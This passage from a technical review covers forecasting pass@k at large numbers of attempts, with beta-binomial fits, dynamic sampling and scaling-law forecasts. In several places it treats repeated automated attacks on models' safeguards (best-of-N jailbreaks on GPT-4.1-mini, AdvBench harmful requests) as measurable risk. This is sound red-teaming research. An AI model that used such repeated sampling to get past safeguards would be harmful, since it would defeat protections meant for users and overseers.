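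1 − pass@k = Γ(5) × Γ(4.5 + k) / (Γ(4.5) × Γ(5 + k))

which approaches 2.06/√k for large k. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every task has p = 0.1.

| Attempts | Every task at 10% | Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 45.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.9% |

The two benchmarks have the same pass@1 but very different shares of tasks with p near zero. In the Beta distribution, 23% of tasks have p below 1% and 7.4% have p below 0.1%. These shares are close to the failure rates after 100 attempts (20.2%) and 1,000 attempts (6.5%), as expected from the 1/k rule.

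As in Stroebl and colleagues' model, later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. In this example, the tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts have an average success rate of only 0.48% on the next attempt. On the benchmark of equally hard tasks, that rate would still be 10%.

The failure rate follows a power law only after many attempts. On the Beta benchmark, it falls by a factor of 1.6 over the first tenfold increase in attempts, 2.7 over the second and 3.1 over the third, approaching the limit of √10, or about 3.16. A forecast based on the slope over the first ten attempts would be far too pessimistic. The negative logarithm of pass@k settles into a roughly constant rate of decline sooner on this benchmark, falling by factors of 2.9, 3.5 and 3.4 over the same three increases.

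The far end of the curve also depends on very few tasks. A benchmark of 128 tasks drawn from this distribution would have about 26 unsolved after 100 attempts, 8 after 1,000 and between 2 and 3 after 10,000, so replacing a few tasks could visibly change the result. The hardest of the 128 would typically have a success rate of around 1 in 90,000, so the curve would change from a power law to an exponential after a few hundred thousand attempts.

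### What the data show

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation using Brown and colleagues' data from Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems. They estimated each problem's single-attempt success rate and found that the distributions of these rates had hard tails of roughly the required shape. The exponents implied by the distributions agreed closely with those fitted directly to the curves.

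The agreement is good evidence that the tail and the curve match over the measured range. It provides little evidence about success rates far below 1 in 10,000, because Brown and colleagues made only 10,000 attempts per problem. Work by Yona and colleagues suggests that many of these successes were probably lucky guesses. The mathematics still holds for guesses, but then the tail describes how easy the answers are to guess rather than how hard the problems are to solve.

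Data on repeated attempts to defeat models' safeguards showed the same pattern, with one exception. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. At least one of the permitted attempts succeeded on every item, so the data contained no tail of very hard items. The same analysis explains both the power laws and the exception, which makes the exception a useful check on the theory.

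It is less clear why so many benchmarks have this kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers deliberately choose tasks with a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to datasets with striking patterns such as power laws. Both explanations are conjectures, and neither guarantees that a new benchmark will show a power law.

### Tasks with no chance of success

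Some tasks have a success rate of exactly zero. The tests may reject every correct answer, or the task may need a tool that the model does not have. If a share s of the tasks is impossible, pass@k can never exceed 1 − s, and the failure rate becomes

1 − pass@k ≈ s + (1 − s) × C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Levi allows for this in his 2024 formula by multiplying the whole curve by a maximum pass@k.

Tests with few attempts can fail to reveal the ceiling. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible and the success rates of the rest follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution. A forecaster measures pass@k up to 100 attempts and plots −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes. The plotted value falls by a factor of 2.69 from 1 to 10 attempts and 2.71 from 10 to 100, which looks like an almost perfect power law. Extending the line gives the forecasts below.

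| Attempts | True pass@k | Forecast from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | measured |
| 10 | 40.8% | measured |
| 100 | 71.8% | measured |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 95.6% |

At 10,000 attempts, the forecast failure rate is 4.4%, but the true rate is 11.9%. The curve was straight between 1 and 100 attempts only by coincidence. Without the impossible tasks, it would have been steeper between 10 and 100 attempts than between 1 and 10, but the ceiling those tasks put on the success rate happened to cancel the difference.

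Coverage can also level off and then rise again after many more attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 80% of tasks and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the other 20%. Coverage is 79.9% after 10 attempts and only 80.2% after 1,000, but almost 100% after a million. A tester cannot tell a very small chance of success from zero by counting failures alone, but can also run a known correct solution through the verifier to check that it passes, as Brown and colleagues did.

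### The exponent belongs to the model and the benchmark

A task's success rate depends on the model and the test procedure. The exponent b describes the distribution of those rates, so it depends on both the model and the benchmark. The Pythia results show how much b can vary between models on the same problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports measured exponents for two other pairings of model and benchmark, both in coding.

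| Model | Benchmark | Quantity fitted | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | −log(pass@k) | 0.194 |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | −log(pass@k) | 0.315 |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | −log(pass@k) | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 1 − pass@k | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 agent | SWE-bench Lite | 1 − pass@k | 0.12 |

Small differences in b greatly change how many attempts are needed. Halving −log(pass@k) takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about 36 times as many for Pythia 70M and 6.5 times as many for Pythia 12B.

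Fitting −log(pass@k) and fitting 1 − pass@k can give different exponents, because the two quantities are nearly equal only when pass@k is close to 1. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage had reached only 56% after 250 attempts. The earlier curve through Brown and colleagues' first and last points used −log(pass@k) and has an exponent of about 0.21, whereas using 1 − pass@k would give about 0.12. Comparing exponents across papers therefore requires checking which quantity each paper fitted.

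Benchmark designers can change the exponent without changing the model. Removing the 23% of tasks with p below 1% from the Beta example would raise pass@1,000 from 93.5% to over 99.99%, and the power law would disappear. Doubling the size of the benchmark by adding tasks that the model always solves would halve the failure rate at every k but leave the exponent the same. A benchmark meant for forecasting therefore needs tasks with a wide, continuous range of low success rates. A gap in that range produces a false plateau like the one above.

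The hard tail also affects how testers should spend a fixed budget. If a tester takes the tasks one at a time and tries each until the model solves it, the expected number of attempts per task is the average of 1/p. Meir and colleagues point out that this average is infinite when b is below 1. In the Beta example, half of the tasks need no more than 13 attempts, but the average is infinite because a few need enormous numbers of attempts. On a real benchmark with no impossible tasks, the average is finite, but the hardest tasks can still use up most of the budget.

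Meir and colleagues instead attempt each task once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. They prove that this solves more tasks on average than working through them one at a time with the same number of attempts. In simulations using the recorded SWE-bench Lite runs, reaching 25% coverage took 922 attempts with this method and 16,165 when working through the tasks one at a time.

### How training changes the hard tail

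The Pythia exponents rise with model size. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies how training affects the tail, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A learner uses linear regression to predict a number from fixed features of each question. Every question has a true average answer, but individual answers scatter around it, much more widely for some questions than for others. The learner sees one answer to each of N training questions. At test time, Levi draws k fresh answers to a new question and counts a success if any of them falls within a small distance of the learner's prediction.

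This reverses the usual setup, in which the model's answers vary and the correct answer is fixed. Levi argues that the reversal changes the constants but not the exponent when the permitted distance is small.

A question can be hard because its answers scatter so widely that few fall near any given value. Training cannot change this, and it produces a hard tail with a fixed exponent β. A question can also be hard because the learner's prediction is far from the true average, so that fresh answers rarely come close to it. These errors produce another hard tail, with an exponent γ(N) that rises as the learner's average squared error falls. In Levi's analysis, the failure rate is the sum of two power laws:

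1 − pass@k ≈ P × k^(−β) + Q(N) × k^(−γ(N))

The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and dominates at large k, so the observed exponent is the smaller of β and γ(N). With little training data, γ(N) is smaller, and more data makes the curve steeper. Once γ(N) exceeds β, further training can still lower the failure rate but no longer steepens the curve. Levi concludes that developers should favour training until the exponent stops rising, and then more attempts.

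Levi found the predicted rise and levelling off in simulations and two small experiments. One used a linear classifier trained on image features, with disagreement among human labellers as the source of scatter. The other used a small language model, Flan-T5-small, trained on between 10 and 6,309 solutions to GSM8K problems written by a larger model. These experiments support the mechanism, but the models they used are very different from a current frontier model.

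The Pythia exponents fit the first half of the prediction, although those models differ in size rather than training data. The exponents do not clearly level off. Levi also notes that a stronger language model may make the task simpler, which would change β. A low exponent could therefore mean either that the model needs more training or that the tasks are inherently hard for that kind of model, and one curve is not enough to tell which.

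Some training may make the curve flatter. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each training problem and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Under a standard method, problems that the model solves about half the time influence the update most, and problems it never solves have no influence. Easier problems therefore improve faster than the hard tail, so pass@1 can rise while additional attempts become less useful.

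Decugis and colleagues got the highest pass@100 by shifting emphasis to problems with success rates between 25% and 40%. The training method can thus change the exponent even when the architecture and benchmark stay the same. A developer who measures the exponent before a round of reinforcement learning needs to measure it again afterwards.

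## Forecasting success at many attempts from a small sample

Suppose a tester can make B attempts across m tasks and wants to know pass@k for a k far above B/m, the number of attempts available for each task. With 1,000 attempts and 100 tasks, the tester can measure pass@k up to k = 10 and must forecast it for any larger k.

Comparing two methods at only a few attempts can even give the wrong ranking for many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two automated ways of getting GPT-4.1-mini to comply with harmful requests. The method that succeeded less often with a single attempt had the higher success rate by the time each had made 15 attempts.

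Pass@k at large k depends on the hardest problems, where a small sample contains few or no successes. Forecasting methods differ mainly in how they estimate success rates on these problems.

### Three methods

The most common method extends the measured curve. The tester makes N attempts at every task, computes pass@k for each k from 1 to N, and fits a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log k. If the line has slope −b and intercept log a, the forecast is

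pass@k = exp(−a × k^(−b))

Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the tasks' single-attempt success rates, p, and calculate the curve from it. They estimate each task's rate as C/N, its share of successful attempts, and sort the tasks into bins by rate. The lowest bin covers rates too small to measure with N attempts. Although the exact rates in this bin are unknown, the number of tasks in it gives useful information about the hardest tasks. They then choose a type of distribution, such as a Beta distribution rescaled to end at some maximum rate below 1, and find the parameters that best match the number of tasks in each bin. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution gives pass@k.

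Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do without the bins. They assume that success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and fit it directly to the counts. The probability that a task gives C successes in N attempts is then

Pr(C) = choose(N, C) × Be(α + C, β + N − C) / Be(α, β)

where Be(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. It allows both for differences in difficulty between tasks and for luck in the N attempts. A task with no successes needs no special treatment, because the formula gives a probability for C = 0 like any other count. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it as large as possible. The forecast is

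pass@k = 1 − Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k))

The fraction of tasks still unsolved after k attempts equals the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a task where the first j attempts have failed. For large k, this fraction falls as k^(−α), so α corresponds to the exponent b.

### Where the line and the bins go wrong

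Kazdan and colleagues show that pass@k estimates violate two assumptions of ordinary line fitting, that the points are independent and that they all have the same error. If a task has some successes and some failures, its estimated pass@k at one k determines its estimate at every other k, because all of them are calculated from the same number of successes, C. A hundred points therefore contain much less information than a hundred independent measurements.

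The errors also differ greatly in size. For a task with a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 percentage points for pass@100. Averaging over many tasks reduces both errors, but the pass@100 estimate is still much noisier. The fit gives all 100 points equal weight, and 90 of them lie between k = 11 and k = 100.

A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes can give a wrong forecast even without noise, because the failure rate may follow a power law only when the number of attempts, k, is large. Suppose the failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term is larger at small k, but the second shrinks more slowly and eventually becomes the larger one. A line through the failure rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.025% at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 0.8%.

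When Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned fit put too much of the distribution near zero. They attribute this to the method's wider bins at small values. Overestimating the share of hard tasks makes forecasts too low, and the method did consistently underestimate pass@k at large k on real data. It also treats C/N as the task's true success rate, although C/N can be far off when N is small.

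Schaeffer and colleagues found that the distribution needed a maximum below 1 to fit well, because the highest success rates in their data were often only 1% or 10%. But Kazdan and colleagues found that such a maximum did not improve forecasts.

### A forecast from 1,000 attempts

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and gets the counts below. The third column shows how many tasks the fitted beta-binomial distribution predicts for each count.

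| Successes in ten attempts | Tasks observed | Tasks predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 or more | 0 | 0.3 |

Pass@1 is 9.9%, from 99 successes in 1,000 attempts, and pass@10 is 45%. The likelihood is highest at α = 0.50 and β = 4.58. With these values, the forecasting formula gives a failure rate of 6.5% at 1,000 attempts, so the forecast for pass@1,000 is 93.5%.

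An approximate interval comes from how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Here the variances of α and β are 0.0197 and 2.02, and their covariance is 0.169. At k = 1,000, the log of the failure rate falls by 5.39 per unit of α and rises by 0.115 per unit of β. Its variance is therefore

5.39² × 0.0197 − 2 × 5.39 × 0.115 × 0.169 + 0.115² × 2.02 ≈ 0.39

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.62. Going 1.96 standard errors either way multiplies or divides the failure rate by 3.4, which gives a range from 1.9% to 22%. The same calculation at other values of k gives:

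| Attempts | Forecast pass@k | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.7% | 62% to 89% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 78% to 98% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 87% to 99.7% |

A tester can also get an interval by bootstrapping. The tester draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, then refits, and does this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives the interval.

These intervals hold only if a Beta distribution is the right description. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give a simple interval that does not need this assumption, based on the share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts. If a 95% interval for that share runs from u to v, the failure rate after k attempts lies between u^(k/N) and v. The upper limit holds because more attempts cannot raise the failure rate, and the lower limit is the failure rate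 if all tasks were equally hard. In the example, u is 45% and v is 65%, so pass@1,000 lies between 35% and nearly 100%. Most of the precision of the 78% to 98% interval therefore comes from assuming a Beta distribution.

A straight line through the values of log(−log(pass@k)) at 1 and 10 attempts does fairly well on this example, forecasting a pass@1,000 of 90.9%. However, Kazdan and colleagues print the regression with −log(pass@k) on the vertical axis, not its logarithm. That version, fitted at the same two numbers of attempts, gives a pass@100 of 205%. They report that their line fits often exceeded 100%, which is impossible with the form that Schaeffer and colleagues use. The comparison by Kazdan and colleagues therefore probably tested a weaker version of the line fit than a careful forecaster would choose.

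### Tests against known answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the binned method and the line fit on synthetic data with a known exponent b, removing tasks and attempts to see how well each method recovered b. The relative error, |estimated b − b| / b, was about ten times lower for the binned method than for the line fit. The binned method also needed two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute to reach the same error, and it did well even when the data came from a different distribution than the one it assumed.

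This tested only the exponent, and pass@k also depends on the constant a. Even if the constant is right, estimating the exponent at 0.33 when it is really 0.30 makes the forecast failure rate at 10,000 attempts about 24% too low. On real data, Schaeffer and colleagues checked only that the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts of pass@k itself, for k from 10 to 1,000, using records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 tasks. The tasks came from CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with three to six models for each. The paper describes the budgets for making a forecast in two ways, as 1 to 100 attempts per task and as 10 to 1,000 attempts in total. But its main comparison uses 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 for each of 128 tasks.

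The forecasts were scored by mean squared error against pass@k calculated from all 10,000 attempts per task. On MATH, the beta-binomial method had the lowest error for almost every budget and value of k. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', which makes its typical error less than a third of theirs. But this method also selected which tasks to attempt as it went along, while the others spread their attempts evenly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the beta-binomial fit.

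Feng and colleagues later changed the last step of the forecast. They fit the same beta-binomial distribution but keep only α, and start from the failure rate measured at N attempts:

failure rate at k = measured failure rate at N × (N/k)^α

This makes the forecast match the measurement at N even if the Beta distribution fits imperfectly. In the example, 55% × (10/1,000)^0.50 is about 5.5%, which gives a pass@1,000 of 94.5%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on attacks against models' safeguards, using 100 attempts per request to forecast the result for 1,000. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.

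Singh and Singh checked the beta-binomial forecast on four sets of Brown and colleagues' records. They removed sampling noise by calculating the success counts expected from an unlimited number of similar tasks, each attempted 64 times. To calculate the true values, they added half a success and half a failure to each task's record, so that a task with no successes in 10,000 attempts did not count as impossible.

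| Model and benchmark | True pass@1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast failure rate ÷ true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 93.4% | 91.3% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 97.0% | 95.7% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.999% | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 31.9% | 27.7% | 1.06 |

All four forecasts of pass@1,000 are within about four percentage points of the actual values, but on GSM8K the forecast failure rate is about 200 times too low. The model solves one of the 127 GSM8K tasks 0.13% of the time and every other task more than 20% of the time. A smooth Beta distribution fitted to these counts has almost no tasks near zero, so it misses the hard one. The resulting error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters for a benchmark score, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster who is interested in the hard task or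 wants to know how often a safeguard will hold.

### Spending more attempts on the hardest tasks

Splitting the budget evenly across tasks wastes many attempts. Whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75% barely affects its pass@1,000, since the model will solve the task either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore use the results so far to choose which task to attempt next, a method they call dynamic sampling. They always pick the task with the fewest successes, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

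Until every task has one success, dynamic sampling amounts to Meir and colleagues' method of cycling through the unsolved tasks and dropping each one once the model solves it. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks have a success rate of 30% per attempt, the other 50 are impossible, and the budget is 2,000 attempts. An even split gives every task 20 attempts. Dynamic sampling uses about 170 attempts to solve each of the easier tasks once, which leaves about 37 for each impossible task.

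Kazdan and colleagues support the idea with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the tester already knew every task's success rate p, the best number of attempts at each task would be proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1))

The formula gives the most attempts to tasks with a success rate of p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. Such a task should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a success rate of 1%. The formula gives no attempts to impossible tasks, but a tester cannot recognise them in advance, so dynamic sampling keeps trying them.

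Choosing tasks this way does not distort the beta-binomial likelihood, because each choice depends only on results already in the data. It does distort C/N, which averages 52% if the tester stops after the first success on a task with a 30% success rate. The line fit cannot use such data directly, because it needs the same number of attempts at every task.

The evidence that dynamic sampling helps by itself comes only from synthetic data. Kazdan and colleagues say that, on the real datasets, they could not easily separate its effect from that of the fit. In one synthetic test, they drew the success rates of 64 tasks evenly from 0 to 1 and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 attempts. The figures below are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

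| Method | Even split | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Changing the fit helped far more than changing the allocation of attempts, and the uncertainty ranges for the two beta-binomial results overlap. However, the test favours the beta-binomial method because an even spread from 0 to 1 is the Beta(1, 1) distribution.

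Dynamic sampling helped most when there were many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. It makes little difference when most tasks are hard, because few drop out early and the attempts stay spread almost evenly across tasks.

### Tasks with no successes

After a model has failed a task 100 times in a row, its success rate per attempt could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Its chance of solving the task at least once in 1,000 more attempts is 63% at the higher rate but only 10% at the lower one. Even a model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20, and it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 more attempts.

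A fitted distribution fills this gap with information from the other tasks. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does so for 57 individual problems. It fits one Beta(α, β) distribution to all of them and then updates it with each problem's own record, giving Beta(α + C, β + N − C). For a task that is still unsolved after N attempts, the chance of a success by attempt k is then approximately

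1 − (N/k)^α

With N = 100 and k = 1,000, the forecast probability of success is 68% if α is 0.5 but only 37% if α is 0.2. Both forecasts are based on the same 100 failures, so the forecast for an unsolved task depends heavily on α, which is estimated largely from tasks the model did solve.

This would be less worrying if a poor fit always showed up in the counts, but it does not. Take the example with 55 unsolved tasks and suppose that 10% of all tasks are impossible, while the rest follow a Beta distribution. The best fit then has α = 0.61 and β = 4.98. It predicts 55.0 tasks with no successes, 19.8 with one and 11.1 with two, and its likelihood is practically the same as before. The forecasts, however, are different:

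| Attempts | Beta distribution | Beta distribution with 10% impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.7% | 76.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 89.2% |

The 1,000 attempts give no reason to prefer either column. To choose between them, the tester could make another 990 attempts at each of the 55 unsolved tasks. The plain Beta distribution predicts that the model would solve about 48 of them, and the alternative predicts about 42. But running all of these attempts would take more than 50,000 attempts in total, and the tester would then largely be measuring pass@1,000 rather than forecasting it.

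Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their model with a separate group of impossible tasks. Testers can use this version to see how much the forecast changes with the size of that group, but they have to guess the size unless they have other evidence, such as a known solution that fails the verifier.

### More tasks or more attempts per task

With 400 tasks and the same proportions of successes, the interval for pass@1,000 in the example would shrink from 78–98% to 88–96%. However, the plain Beta distribution and the alternative with impossible tasks would still fit almost equally well, so the narrower interval would leave out the main source of doubt, which is the choice between them.

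Singh and Singh prove that, in general, N attempts per task are not enough to determine pass@k when k is larger than N, even with unlimited tasks. If p is a task's chance of success on each attempt, the chance of any particular number of successes in N attempts is a polynomial in p of degree N. The success counts therefore determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N across tasks. Calculating pass@k requires averages up to p^k, so different distributions of p can give the same counts but different values of pass@k.

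Two benchmarks can give the same results with a few attempts per task and different results with many. For example, success rates on one benchmark might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, while on another, half the tasks have a success rate of 21.1% and half have one of 78.9%. With three attempts per task, both benchmarks give 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes on a quarter of the tasks each, on average. After 30 attempts, the expected share of tasks still unsolved is 3.2% on the first benchmark and 0.04% on the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair that cannot be distinguished with 64 attempts per task.

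They also calculated the widest range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with the counts in Brown and colleagues' data. For this they used the recorded success rates without adding half-successes.

| Model and benchmark | Recorded failure rate | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
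| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts per task removes nearly all the ambiguity in these four cases. But the ranges assume that the tester knows the exact share of tasks with each count, which would require an unlimited number of tasks. A real benchmark of 100 or 200 tasks leaves much more uncertainty. The width of the range also depends on the details of the distribution. Singh and Singh built five sets of tasks that shared the same nine hard tasks and differed only in the easy ones. At 64 attempts per task, the relative width of the range varied across the sets by a factor of more than 10^16.

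In simulations with 159 tasks, Feng and colleagues recovered α and β almost as well from 50 attempts per task as from 1,000. This seems to support a more optimistic view, but they drew the success rates from a Beta distribution, so the fit could not be wrong in the way that Singh and Singh describe.

Unlike measuring pass@1, forecasting pass@1,000 requires both enough tasks for a stable fit and enough attempts per task to estimate success rates on the hardest tasks.

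### Checking the assumptions

The beta-binomial forecast relies on several assumptions that a tester can at least partly check.

| Assumption | What can break it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the same task are independent | Files left over from earlier attempts, or cached answers | Reset the environment each time and look for successes that cluster in batches |
| Each task's success rate stays the same | A change of model version, prompt, temperature, token budget or verifier | Compare success rates in the first and second halves of the attempts |
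| The chosen distribution suits the tasks | Impossible tasks, or one hard task far from the rest | Compare observed counts with fitted ones, then refit with a different distribution |
| The tasks represent those of interest | A benchmark that is easier or more varied than real use | Fit the distribution to half the tasks and predict the counts on the other half |

Bay and Yearick measured a correlation between attempts at the same task, which is compatible with independence in this sense. Under the beta-binomial distribution, this correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.16 in the example. Independence fails if one attempt changes the chance of success on another, so methods in which the model learns from earlier failures need a different kind of forecast.

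How testers collect attempts can also matter. In the records of attacks on models' safeguards that Schaeffer and colleagues used, testers ran attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after a success or 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is why the line fit and the binned fit agreed less closely on those records than on Brown and colleagues' data.

Changing the token budget changes the success rates, so α and β fitted at one budget may not hold at another. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a beta-binomial distribution jointly to ten attempts per question at six budgets, from 128 to 4,096 tokens. The fit lets the average success rate vary with the budget but uses one parameter for all budgets to describe how widely the rates spread around that average.

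The most direct way to check a forecast is to hold back part of the sample. With 100 attempts per task, a tester can fit the distribution to ten random attempts per task, forecast pass@90, and compare the forecast with an unbiased estimate from the other 90. Repeating this with different random splits shows how large the error usually is, although every split uses the same tasks. If the forecasts are consistently too high, the benchmark may contain more very hard tasks than the fitted distribution implies. Dynamic sampling complicates this check because it leaves too few attempts at the easier tasks, so the tester should first set aside a sample with the same number of attempts at every task.

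Passing the check is good evidence for forecasts over the same range, but weaker evidence for forecasts at larger numbers of attempts. Forecasting pass@90 from ten attempts mostly tests tasks with success rates of about 1% or more, whereas pass@10,000 depends on rates near 0.01%. In the example with impossible tasks, the two distributions differ by about three points at 100 attempts and almost nine at 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues face the same limit at a larger scale. Their data has only 10,000 attempts per task, and they note that AI developers may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they tested.

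## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

A developer can't sample from a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to plot smaller models' scores against their training compute and extend the curve. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

A larger model's loss can be forecast well from smaller models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and it falls smoothly as training compute grows. Task scores are harder to forecast.

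### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of a task score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The law it fitted was

−mean(log(pass rate)) = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and the mean is over problems. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.6.

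| Share of the final model's compute | −mean(log(pass rate)) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.39 | 68% |

If the factor over the last three steps were 0.65 instead, the final pass rate would be 61%.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the law applies only to problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The chart in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers 23 problems from the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

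The result is impressive but narrower than a forecast of a benchmark score. A mean of logarithms gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but its typical pass rate, as the table defines it, is only 3%. The forecast also excludes the 15 hardest problems, the ones where a larger model might do something new.

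OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale, and that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Multiple-choice tests give even weak models a score above zero, so they might seem easier to forecast. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues explain why they are not. The software that scores these tests often doesn't ask the model to write an answer. It calculates the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the options:

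1. Take the log-probability of the right option.
2. Convert it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Score the question 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 if not.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly each step's result correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rank correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after the first step. The second step cannot change a rank correlation, but the third reduced that share to about 40%, and the fourth lowered the correlations further.

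The wrong options cause the damage. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question. The probabilities they assign to the options are small because a model could continue the question with any text.

| Training compute | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% | 1 |
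| 10 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 40% | 1 |

The probability of the right option quadruples each time, but its share stays at 40%, and the score falls to 0 and then recovers. The answer is always correct when the share is above 50% and always wrong when it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

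Averaging over many questions does not solve this. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them overtakes or drops below the right option, so movements in opposite directions need not cancel. The Brier score, a smoother measure based on squared errors in the shares, did not restore the correlation either, because it also depends on the shares given to the wrong options.

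Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They did not test this, and it may be difficult because the probability of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude among questions where the right option had the same probability.

### Measuring success rates near zero

Tests in which the model writes its own answer have no list of wrong options, but small models may almost never pass them. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each HumanEval problem and makes one attempt at each, it has an 85% chance of scoring zero. A single success would give it a score of 0.6%, six times its true rate. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the tester would expect about 164 successes and could estimate the average rate to within about 8% of its true value.

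Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a forecasting method on this idea. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples a task until the model has passed it r times, with r as low as 1 or 2 and a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Like dynamic sampling, PassUntil uses most of its attempts on hard tasks.

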